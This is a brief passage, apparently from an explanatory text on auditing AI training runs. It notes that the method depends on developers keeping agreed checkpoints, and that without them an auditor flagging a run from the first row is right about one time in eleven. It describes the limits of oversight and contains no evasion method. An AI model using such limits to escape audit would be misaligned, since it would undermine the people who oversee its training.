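All of this depends on the developer having kept the checkpoints, which the developer and auditor should agree on before training starts. If the developer has no checkpoints and gives no explanation, an auditor who flagged a run from the first row has about a one in eleven chance of being right.
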